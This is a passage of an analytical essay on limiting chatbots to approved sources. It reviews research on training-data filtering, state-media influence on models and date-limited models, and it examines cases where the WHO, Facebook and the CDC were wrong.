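None of these comparisons isolates the effect of restricting sources. OpenEvidence also uses a different model and different instructions and is designed for doctors, and Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation in general. A cleaner test would run one model twice with the same prompt and change only which sources it may read. The Icelandic study came close to doing this.

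### Well-defined questions and disputed ones

Most of the medical questions have answers that doctors agree on. The sample that Feng and colleagues published includes the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass, and how soon after giving birth a woman with prediabetes should have her blood sugar checked. One or two are less settled, such as whether statins affect mental decline in older people. The study is therefore relevant to building a reference tool for doctors but provides little evidence about disputes among experts. On a disputed question, a doctor asked which answer is "more accurate" may choose the one they already agree with.

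Even well-defined medical tests have the circularity problem when the evidence is weak. *Battle of the Bots* took its correct answers from clinical guidelines. One question was about what makes a patient more likely to develop an infection after a fracture, and most of the tools gave a familiar condition such as diabetes or kidney disease. The guideline's answer was smoking, which every expert on the panel had endorsed on the basis of weak evidence. Those tools therefore failed to match an answer that rests more on the panel's agreement than on data.

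Medical tools face the same coverage problem as the Icelandic archive, although their sources are far larger and more current. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), an early version of OpenEvidence gave a relevant, evidence-based answer to only 24% of the questions, and general models available then did so for 2% to 10%. ChatRWD, which carries out a new comparative study when asked, did so for 58%. It did particularly well on questions that no published study had addressed, which no list of existing literature can answer. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) also found that many clinical questions fall outside published research. The best of the three evidence sources it compared supported a high-confidence answer about half the time, as judged by an AI model.

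Long COVID is closer to a contested medical question, because researchers still disagree about its causes and treatment. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a long COVID chatbot that starts from expert consensus and adds newer research. Six specialists chose 50 questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The chatbot averaged 4.31 and OpenEvidence 4.27, effectively a tie. However, three of OpenEvidence's answers, and none of the chatbot's, received the lowest possible score on at least one measure. Both tools rely on vetted sources and the comparison included no general model, so the scores can't show whether the restriction helped or whether either tool left out a view that some specialists hold.

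## How filtering the training text changes a model

Tests of OpenEvidence can't separate the effects of selected training text and restricted retrieval, but some researchers have studied training text directly and found that filtering it can remove most of a model's knowledge of a subject. Filtering out falsehood or political slant is much harder, because the usual filters select pages by how they are written, where they come from or what they are about, and none of these shows whether a page is true.

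### What a filter looks at

Developers usually start with an archive of the web, such as Common Crawl, and discard most of it. The simplest filter removes every page on a listed site but misses copies on other sites. Other filters discard pages because of their form, such as pages that keep repeating the same lines.

A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text the developer considers good. The developer trains it on examples of that text and on random web pages. A topic filter identifies pages on a particular subject, using keywords, a classifier or both.

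Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a Common Crawl sample several standard filters kept.

| Filter | Text kept |
|---|---|
| Requires common English words, such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| Removes repetitive pages | 45.3% |
| Keeps only English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the rules above and similar ones) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus a quality classifier and removal of duplicates) | 2.1% |

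A classifier gives each page a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for removing a page. In an invented example, 20,000 of a million political pages are propaganda. A strict threshold might catch 90% of the propaganda and wrongly flag 10% of everything else, removing 18,000 pages of propaganda and 98,000 legitimate ones. A looser threshold might catch 60% and wrongly flag 1%, removing 12,000 pages of propaganda and 9,800 legitimate ones. The strict threshold therefore removes 6,000 more pages of propaganda, but also 88,200 more legitimate pages.

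In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that might help someone make a weapon. They flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". Deleting every flagged document removed 9.36% of the text for the last stage of training. Having a classifier check the flagged documents first reduced this to 4.96%, because it cleared almost half of them.

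The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, which makes sense when the topic is weapons. On a contested question, though, an overcautious topic filter would remove articles that rebut a claim along with those that make it, because both use the same keywords.

### Whose writing counted as good

OpenAI filtered training text for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, with a classifier that used Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended by Reddit users as examples of good text. A classifier trained this way can also learn patterns its designers didn't intend. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and tested it on articles from US high school newspapers.

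Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools, or from places that were richer, more urban or had more college graduates. These effects were small. Articles from places where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher scored only one point higher on average, and all the school characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation in scores. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

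The filter did not separate accurate news from inaccurate news. The researchers used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets with a good record for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. The filter also gave Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays lower scores than fan fiction.

This was one early filter, and newer ones use different examples. But any classifier that learns from examples of good writing can let through a false article written in the style of a news agency. To remove false claims, a developer needs information about the claims themselves, or at least about who published them.

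### Do large models need filtered text?

Mohri and colleagues asked whether quality filtering makes models more capable. They took random samples of Common Crawl, containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They let the models train on the same text many times to find the best result each dataset could produce, however much computation that took. They mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, including educational writing.

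The researchers used the smallest sample to compare unfiltered text with the five filtered versions in the table above. The 15-million-parameter model did worse when trained on unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, no matter how long training lasted. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with no filter. Larger models even improved when the researchers added pages with their words shuffled into random order. A shuffled page about France still contains the word "Paris", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

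Developers are still far from being able to skip filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb on a full-sized archive of 240 trillion tokens only after about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs, although they cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 by 2030. With a limited training budget, choosing the text produces a better model. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 models did significantly better on eight standard tasks after training on 172 billion filtered tokens than after training on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

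The projection also extrapolates far from a small experiment. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, which a large model soon uses up. The researchers tested larger samples with just one of the five filters, and they did not study the later stages of training that turn a model into a chatbot.

Mohri and colleagues expect false text that looks reliable to do harm, however large the model. This exception is the most important part of their paper for contested questions. If a model reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough, it will learn the wrong capital. They argue that such text is rare, and to check this, they had an AI model sort web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The gap was about as wide or wider in the other three subjects.

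But those questions, such as ones about the moons of Jupiter, have settled answers that hardly anyone has a motive to dispute. On a contested question, many people write on each side, and some of the false pages imitate news reports. GPT-3's filter would not have removed these pages, since it scored unreliable outlets about as highly as reliable ones. A quality filter therefore mostly removes text that does little harm to a large model, and it may keep the text most likely to make the model's answers wrong.

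### Training on true documents

A developer could instead leave the original corpus alone and train the finished model further (fine-tune it) on accurate documents, in the expectation that it will produce fewer made-up claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a test of this idea on three models with roughly 7 billion parameters each.

The researchers fine-tuned some copies of each model on Wikipedia text and others on the model's own writing, from which they had removed doubtful claims. They identified these claims either by checking each claim against Wikipedia or by using a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table gives the results for one model, Mistral, when it wrote biographies of people who weren't in the fine-tuning data.

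| Fine-tuning text | Claims that were correct | Claims per answer | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63 | 1% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10 | 27% |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11 | 28% |
| Model's own, kept by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29% |

Wikipedia text helped here, but less than the model's own text did. In other tests it made models less accurate. When Llama 2 described the plots of books and films, 47% of its claims were correct before fine-tuning on Wikipedia summaries and 26% were correct after. Earlier research on short answers had found a similar problem with training on true facts that the model hadn't already learned. This probably happens because such training teaches a model to state things it hasn't learned.

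Much of the improvement in the table came with shorter answers and more refusals, so these models had partly learned to say less. They are also old and small. Even so, the result suggests that if an institution trains a chatbot on an approved archive to make it reliable, the model may pick up the archive's confident manner without retaining its facts. Retrieval is safer if the chatbot is meant to report what the archive contains.

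The probe does not avoid relying on disputed authorities either, because the researchers trained it on labels derived from Wikipedia. It also keeps claims the model already represents as true, so if the original corpus misled the model about a contested question, the probe could well keep the same mistake.

### Political leanings in the text and in the model

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political leanings of models with those of their training text. They sampled six datasets used to train three families of open models, and used other AI models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 2% to 6% of the documents in each dataset leaned either way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3.

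The researchers then scored each dataset on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The score was the number of documents supporting a policy minus the number opposing it, divided by the total of the two. They scored the models on the same issues using 239 statements from European voting guides, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement while varying the wording. Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88, out of a maximum of 1.

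That number is weaker evidence than it seems. Each correlation uses only eight issues, and the weakest, 0.66 for a model called Pythia, could be due to chance. The four datasets of general text also correlated with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that changing the text would change the model to the same degree.

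It does suggest that ordinary filtering has little effect on political direction. Developers had curated those four datasets to different extents, but all four leaned the same way on every issue. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the two more heavily curated datasets and by 2.3 and 2.6 to 1 in the others. Curation may have reduced the imbalance, but the datasets' different sources could also explain the gap. The largest imbalance, 6.3 to 1, was in a set of example conversations used for fine-tuning, which a filter on web text would not affect.

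A developer who filtered for politics directly could easily make the slant worse. When the researchers tested their sorting method on news articles that people had rated, it recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. If a developer used it to remove partisan articles from a balanced set of 100 on each side, 41 left-leaning articles and 25 right-leaning ones would remain.

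### State media in the training text

An experiment with Chinese news provides stronger evidence that text can change a model's political answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and almost 200,000 from an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They looked for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, an open dataset for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, making up 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion and outnumbering documents from Chinese Wikipedia 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

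Next, the researchers gave a Llama 2 model further training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered Chinese-language questions about China more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

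Commercial companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of the same influence. They asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both Chinese and English, and nine people compared translated answers without knowing the original language of each. These raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose each answer about equally often. Several other commercial models showed the same pattern when an AI model did the judging, and Waight and colleagues have since published a replication with newer models.

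Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China even without a script, and a comparison between languages can't rule that out. So the researchers also tested 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Answers in a country's language tended to be more favourable to its government when the country had less press freedom. The researchers accept that no single study settles the matter. The Llama 2 experiment shows that the text can have this effect, and the other studies make it likely that the text has already had it in commercial models.

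Blocking a list of sites would not have removed most of this material, because only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. The researchers describe "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages", according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026). A filter that compares passages with the original articles would catch more copies, but someone would have to collect the originals first, and a paraphrase could still get through.

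State media differ in editorial independence. For a dataset released in October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a widely used training corpus (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, 2026). They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media but label them editorially independent, unlike controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. Controlled outlets' share of English-language state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

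The first large rise came in 2016, when controlled outlets more than doubled their pages. The second began in late 2024 because independent publishers told web crawlers to stay away, and their pages in the corpus fell several-fold. These opt-outs acted as a filter that no AI developer had chosen, and they removed much of the more trustworthy text.

The 93% is a share of state media pages, which made up about 0.2% of all the English pages in 2025. The researchers also applied the 2025 labels to every year, and Voice of America and its sister stations were labeled as controlled in 2025 but not in 2024. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%.

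State media make up a larger share of the text in languages with less text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 6.8% of the Māori. The Māori state media pages all come from independent broadcasters, but controlled outlets supply more than half of those in Uyghur and Belarusian. A developer who filtered out every controlled outlet would lose about a tenth of the already limited Uyghur text.

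Li and colleagues also let four models retrieve state media while answering questions about disputed territories. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 comparisons and rose in 2, so state media could still influence answers through retrieval even if it were filtered out of the training text. But this measure treats Wikipedia as correct, and a single reference work can't settle for everyone which country a disputed territory belongs to.

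### How a Latvian company filtered Russian

Tilde, a language technology company in Latvia, built TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain that Russian state-controlled media spread falsehoods that end up on the public web and then in AI systems. To deal with this propaganda, they began with lists of domains like those that regulators such as Latvia's media council have blocked.

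When the Tilde team examined what was left, they still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and propaganda against Ukraine. This fits what Waight and colleagues found in Chinese, where most of the copied text was outside official sites. The Tilde team then used a standard statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they tend to share. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

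The company had good reasons to act, because many of its users live in countries that Russian propaganda targets and a list of sites had already proved inadequate. Five percent is also a modest loss for a language that still has 77.5 billion tokens in the corpus.

But the method sorts documents by topic rather than by viewpoint. An article that calls the invasion of Ukraine a crime and one that calls it a liberation share most of their vocabulary, so they may well end up in the same cluster. The same goes for a Kremlin columnist's account of Stalin and a historian's study of the labour camps. The filter probably also removed writing by Russian exiles, by Ukrainians who write in Russian and by gay Russians about their own lives. Russian law already suppresses much of this last kind of writing, so a filter against Russian propaganda may have deleted some of the same texts.

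The loss applies only to Russian text, so TildeOpen could still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Latvian, Polish and English text. But Waight and colleagues found that a model's answers in a language depend most on its training text in that language. Someone who asks TildeOpen about the war in Russian may therefore get a less detailed answer than someone who asks in Latvian, and the propaganda is aimed mainly at Russian speakers.

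Bergmanis and colleagues could test this prediction. The five benchmarks they used for the base model cover grammar, reading comprehension and school or exam knowledge, and none was designed to detect a change in political answers. The most useful check would be to read a few hundred of the deleted documents and count how many were propaganda. Adding source labels during training might have kept the legitimate articles, though labels would not identify propaganda reposted on ordinary sites. A government could use Tilde's method to remove criticism of itself, and China already regulates what developers may train on.

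### When a document supplies what the filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering a topic out of the training text can keep a model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on weapons-related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about that biology when they couldn't compare several options, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The knowledge stayed hard to restore even when the researchers trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material.

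The researchers then gave the models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could find the answers in the abstracts, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

Later methods remove knowledge more precisely, but a user can still supply it by pasting in an article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a way to delete short medical passages from a document while keeping the rest, so that a model loses medicine but retains biology. This would suit an otherwise useful article that mentions a false claim once. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training steps that push the model away from the unwanted knowledge, which makes that knowledge harder to restore. Its experiments use models of up to about 1 billion parameters and treat medicine as a stand-in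 for dangerous knowledge, so they don't show that the method works on larger models or other subjects.

Filtering propaganda out of the training text therefore doesn't keep it out of the answers of a chatbot that searches the web. It may even make the chatbot easier to fool. A model can more easily trace a claim to Chinese state media, as ChatGPT did in NPR's test, if its training text included those outlets and criticism of them. A model trained on neither would have nothing to compare the claim against when it appeared in a search result. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could use a supplied passage, not whether they could doubt one, so the idea that filtering makes a chatbot easier to fool remains a reasonable suspicion.

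The same result eases the worry that filters remove too much. If TildeOpen lacks Russian writing about the war, an application built on it can retrieve some. The gap is permanent only for a model that has no search tool, or one whose search allowlist leaves out the same sources as its training corpus did.

### Models that have read nothing recent

Some researchers filter training text by date, which removes any later text that could correct errors in what remains. The largest of the resulting models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* describes how Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. According to The Decoder, the model predicts that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

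The model wrongly doubted that the war would come, as well-informed people did in 1930. Its inherited prejudices better illustrate what worries opponents of restriction. Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts* compares the model to a gentleman of the imperial era who is "amazingly well-read, and yet full of bad ideas". Many of those ideas were respectable at the time, and the journals and reference books in the corpus would often have supported them. The model can't use an objection that nobody had yet written down, however carefully it weighs its sources.

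Other models have different cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists Ranke-4B, a family with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several of these models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. By its measure, talkie does 41% worse on later text, and TypewriterLM, which stops at 1913, does 30% worse. Llama 3.1, an ordinary model with a 2023 cutoff, does 42% worse. Current models are therefore also limited by the cutoff of their training text, but people notice it less because the date is recent and a search tool usually makes up for it.

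Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 isn't a good substitute for filtering its training text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, cites Underwood and colleagues' argument that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronisms. Removing an idea from a model's training is therefore much more thorough than giving the model a rule about how it answers.

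A corpus of approved sources has one advantage over a corpus with a fixed cutoff date, such as Talkie's, which ends at 1930. When the approved bodies revise their positions, the developer can retrain the model on their new publications. But a corpus of approved sources could be worse at preserving dissent. Talkie's developers selected text by date, so its corpus can include cranks, dissenters and minority reports alongside the textbooks. If they had kept only what the leading institutions of 1930 approved, they would have lost many of the people who were already arguing against the period's bad ideas.

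The makers of talkie could measure what a model loses when it is trained only on approved sources. They have already trained a modern model, listed on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page, with the same design and amount of computation, so that researchers can compare the two. They could train a third model on only the textbooks, official reports and leading journals from the period of talkie's training text. Researchers could then ask this model and talkie about theories that most experts rejected in 1930 and later accepted, and compare how fairly their answers present those theories.

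## What happens when a vetted authority is wrong

Any list of approved sources will include an authority that is wrong about something. A system limited to that authority will repeat the mistake until the authority corrects it or someone edits the list. Three recent cases show how long that can take. Today's chatbots didn't exist during the first two, so we inferred what a restricted one would have answered from what the authority had published at the time.

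### The World Health Organization and airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". It said the droplets carrying the virus were too heavy to hang in the air. Many scientists thought that people could also catch the virus by breathing in aerosols, particles small enough to float. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of the WHO's statements, shows that the organization accepted this view in stages.

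| Date | The WHO's position | Time since the tweet |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne | – |
| 9 July 2020 | Outside medical settings, short-range aerosol spread can't be ruled out in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms | 3 months |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can happen in such rooms | 7 months |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended or travel more than a metre | 13 months |
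| 23 December 2021 | Spread through the air is "airborne transmission" | 21 months |

The critics were right about aerosols. Nogrady (2024) reports that Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's former chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the agency should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier, based on the evidence it had at the time. The WHO had a better case on the narrower point that people mostly caught the virus at close range. The dispute was also partly about the word "airborne", which health officials reserved for particles of five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) or less. That cut-off had no basis in modern science, according to Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over*. But the claim that droplets fall quickly led early advice to focus on cleaning surfaces, washing hands and keeping a distance, and to neglect masks and ventilation.

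Other reputable bodies disagreed with the WHO almost at once. On 1 April 2020 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine told the White House that the available studies were consistent with people releasing the virus in aerosols when they breathe. The same day, a group of scientists led by the physicist Lidia Morawska emailed two senior WHO officials, and two days later they presented their evidence to the agency's advisers by video, according to Medical Brief. In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal in *Clinical Infectious Diseases* asking health agencies to recognise airborne spread.

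Suppose that in April 2020 a choir director had asked a chatbot restricted to WHO sources whether singers could safely rehearse indoors two metres apart. The chatbot would have answered that the virus wasn't airborne and that one metre was enough. It could have warned the director from 9 July, when a WHO brief mentioned suspected aerosol spread at choir practices. A chatbot that could also read the National Academies' letter would have had grounds for a warning three months earlier.

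In CU Anschutz's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022), the epidemiologist May Chu explains the delay by saying that the WHO tends to be conservative because it doesn't want to publish something that later proves incorrect. That would explain a reply of "we don't know yet", but not a flat denial that COVID was airborne, which needed as much evidence as the claim that it was. A model restricted to an authority like this also can't distinguish statements that report a finding from statements made while the authority is still waiting for one.

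### Facebook's rule against a "man-made" virus

Facebook made a mistake on 8 February 2021 when, after consulting the WHO and other health organisations, it began removing posts that called COVID-19 "man-made or manufactured". It stopped on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the policy, announced both decisions in updates to his post *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020). Reuters reported in *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) that President Joe Biden had just ordered an inquiry into the same question.

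Facebook's published list named only the claim that the virus was man-made. A natural virus could also have come from a laboratory, by infecting someone who worked there, but a moderator or a language model applying such a rule could easily treat the two claims as one.

Facebook's error was to treat the virus's origin as settled, when nobody has established whether it came from a laboratory. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group judged that the available evidence favoured a jump from animals, but it couldn't exclude a laboratory accident, partly because China had not shared the data the group asked for. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions. Most of them judged in 2021, with low confidence, that the virus probably was not genetically engineered, so Facebook's reversal did not vindicate people who had called it man-made.

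Official sources had been more careful than Facebook. On 30 April 2020 the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies agreed with scientists that the virus was not man-made, but added that it was still examining whether a laboratory accident had caused the outbreak. In February 2021 the head of a WHO team in Wuhan called such an accident "extremely unlikely". But on 30 March the WHO's director-general said the possibility needed further investigation.

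A chatbot that retrieved the WHO's latest statements could therefore have reported in early April that the question was open. A chatbot with Facebook's rule in its prompt would have called the claim that the virus was man-made debunked until late May, and if it confused that claim with the claim of a laboratory accident, it would have dismissed both. A rule that forbids a specific claim reflects the authority's advice on the day someone wrote the rule, so it can stay in force after the authority has become less certain.

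The same list from February 2021 also banned the claim that vaccines cause autism. A developer who had copied it would still have been giving the right answer on autism in 2026, unlike one who had told the model to follow the CDC.

### The CDC's reversal on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC stated on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism, as Koda reported for CNN. On 19 November, the agency rewrote the page at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency calls its earlier statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that no research has ruled out a role for the vaccines given to infants.

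Much of the page consists of real quotations, such as the 2012 finding by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, that the evidence was "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A federal review in 2021 found no new studies on that vaccine. The research on it is more limited than that on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, for which the CDC concedes that reviewers found strong evidence of no association. A careful answer to a parent could mention this difference.

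But a shortage of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes autism, and the CDC cites the existing studies selectively. It claims that no study supports the view that any vaccine dose given to infants does not cause autism. A 2013 study by CDC researchers compared 256 autistic children with 752 others and found no association between autism and the total quantity of immune-stimulating substances in the vaccines the children had received by age two. The CDC used to cite this study on the page but now omits it.

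The agency cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk of developmental disorders from aluminium in infant vaccines, but then points to the study's supplementary material, which shows a higher rate of Asperger's syndrome in one subgroup. When researchers make dozens of comparisons, some differences will appear by chance, so a single difference justifies further study at most.

The old page was right in substance, and other authorities defended it. The American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 high-quality studies involving over 5.6 million people, in a statement that Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) quotes. On 20 November a coalition of medical, public health and autism groups protested in AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025). The WHO's vaccine safety committee went through 31 studies from 2010 to 2025 and again found no causal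 link, according to CIDRAP's *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

In October 2025, a chatbot limited to the CDC would have told a parent that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. By December it would have said that scientists hadn't ruled one out and that health authorities had ignored evidence for it, even if the company running it hadn't changed the allowlist, the prompt or the model. The new answer would have passed a citation check, because the approved page supported every sentence. MIRAGE's trust table, which scores sites by web address, would have given the page 0.80 before and after the change.

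The layout added a further risk. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed at the top, now with an asterisk. At the bottom, the CDC explained that it had kept the heading only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, who had made an unaltered website a condition of supporting Kennedy's appointment (Mother Jones (2025)). A retrieval system that divides pages into short passages could have fetched only the heading or only the text that contradicts it.

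### How the correction stalled, and what paediatricians did

Eight months later, the CDC had still not restored its earlier position. ABC11's *Dr. Erica Schwartz faces questions about vaccines at CDC director confirmation hearing* (2026) reports that Schwartz, the nominee for CDC director, told senators in July 2026 that there was "overwhelming evidence" that vaccines don't cause autism, but did not commit to removing the page. The following week the agency deleted its note about the agreement with Cassidy and added that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism". Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and backed Schwartz. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* notes that the agency kept the sentence about what studies had not ruled out.

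NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that a publisher retracted a 2010 study in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws. The study had found more autism among boys who received the hepatitis B vaccine, and the CDC's website still cited it after the retraction. An approved page can keep a retracted result in circulation. A system that could also search PubMed, which marks retracted papers, might have found the retraction.

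CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reports that in August Kennedy had yet to produce evidence of a link, but President Donald Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines anyway. The WHO took 21 months to correct a mistake that its scientists came to regret. The CDC's leadership had chosen its new position, so better evidence alone was unlikely to change it.

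Many doctors stopped relying on the CDC. John Snyder, a paediatrician in Amherst, Massachusetts, had used it for 30 years to follow outbreaks, check travel vaccines and reassure worried families. He told Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, that it had become "a completely unreputable source of information". Many paediatricians said they could no longer refer families to the agency, and some began writing their own material. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a separate vaccine schedule, and several states have formed regional alliances to issue joint recommendations.

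Doctors could make this change because they already knew the research and heard from colleagues outside the CDC. A parent using a chatbot limited to CDC sources would have had neither. Whoever maintains an allowlist needs the same outside knowledge to recognise when an approved source has become unreliable, so some person or system involved has to keep reading sources that aren't on the list.

### How long errors last

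Restriction might still be worthwhile if approved sources make fewer mistakes to begin with, even if those mistakes take longer to correct. Suppose a restricted system and an open one answer the same 100 questions, and the restricted system gets 5 wrong while the open one gets 10 wrong. Each year, corrections fix 10% of the restricted system's remaining errors and 30% of the open system's. One wrong answer that lasts a year counts as one error-year.

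| Year | Wrong answers, restricted | Wrong answers, open | Error-years so far, restricted | Error-years so far, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 13.6 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 17.2 | 25.3 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 32.6 | 32.4 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |

The restricted system's errors add up to 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on, or 5/0.10 = 50. The open system's add up to 10/0.30, or about 33. The restricted system makes half as many errors in the first year but more overall, unless corrections fix more than 15% of its errors a year, since 5/0.15 is also about 33. In general, a system that starts with half as many errors has to correct them at least half as fast to do as well overall.

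The advantage of openness takes a long time to appear, though. The open system gives fewer wrong answers from the fourth year, but its running total of wrong answers doesn't fall below the restricted system's until the tenth. If people stop asking a question after two years, as they do with much of the news, the restricted system gives fewer wrong answers overall. But if a service lasts for decades and 100 new questions arrive every year, the restricted system will eventually be giving about 50 wrong answers at any one time and the open system about 33.

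The example also assumes that right answers stay right, but the CDC's did not. An open system can lose right answers too, if a new propaganda campaign fools it. Suppose that 0.5% of the restricted system's right answers become wrong each year, compared with 2% of the open system's. On a fixed set of 100 questions, the restricted system would settle at about 4.8 wrong answers and the open one at about 6.3. With these numbers, the restricted system has fewer wrong answers even in the long run, so the fact that open systems correct themselves faster does not settle the matter.

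Medicine offers some evidence of how often authorities are wrong. Neuman and colleagues (2014) followed 619 of the strongest recommendations in US heart guidelines and found that the next edition kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9% and dropped the rest. These figures show roughly how often an authority changes its mind, but not how many mistakes it has yet to notice. Prasad and colleagues (2013) examined 363 articles from a leading medical journal, each testing an established practice, and found that 40% contradicted the practice. That figure surely overstates the error rate, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt.

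A better test would use questions that people were disputing on a chosen past date. Researchers could give a model web pages from before that date, once from approved sources only and once without restriction. They could then repeat this with pages from each later year and measure how long each wrong answer lasted. They would need to choose the questions without knowing how they turned out, since otherwise they would pick famous reversals. The model's training data would also have to end before the chosen date, which is one use for models trained on historical text.

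Even this test treats the world's evidence as fixed. It wouldn't account for the influence that sources can have on which evidence people collect later, if enough people rely on the same ones.

### Settling too early on the wrong theory

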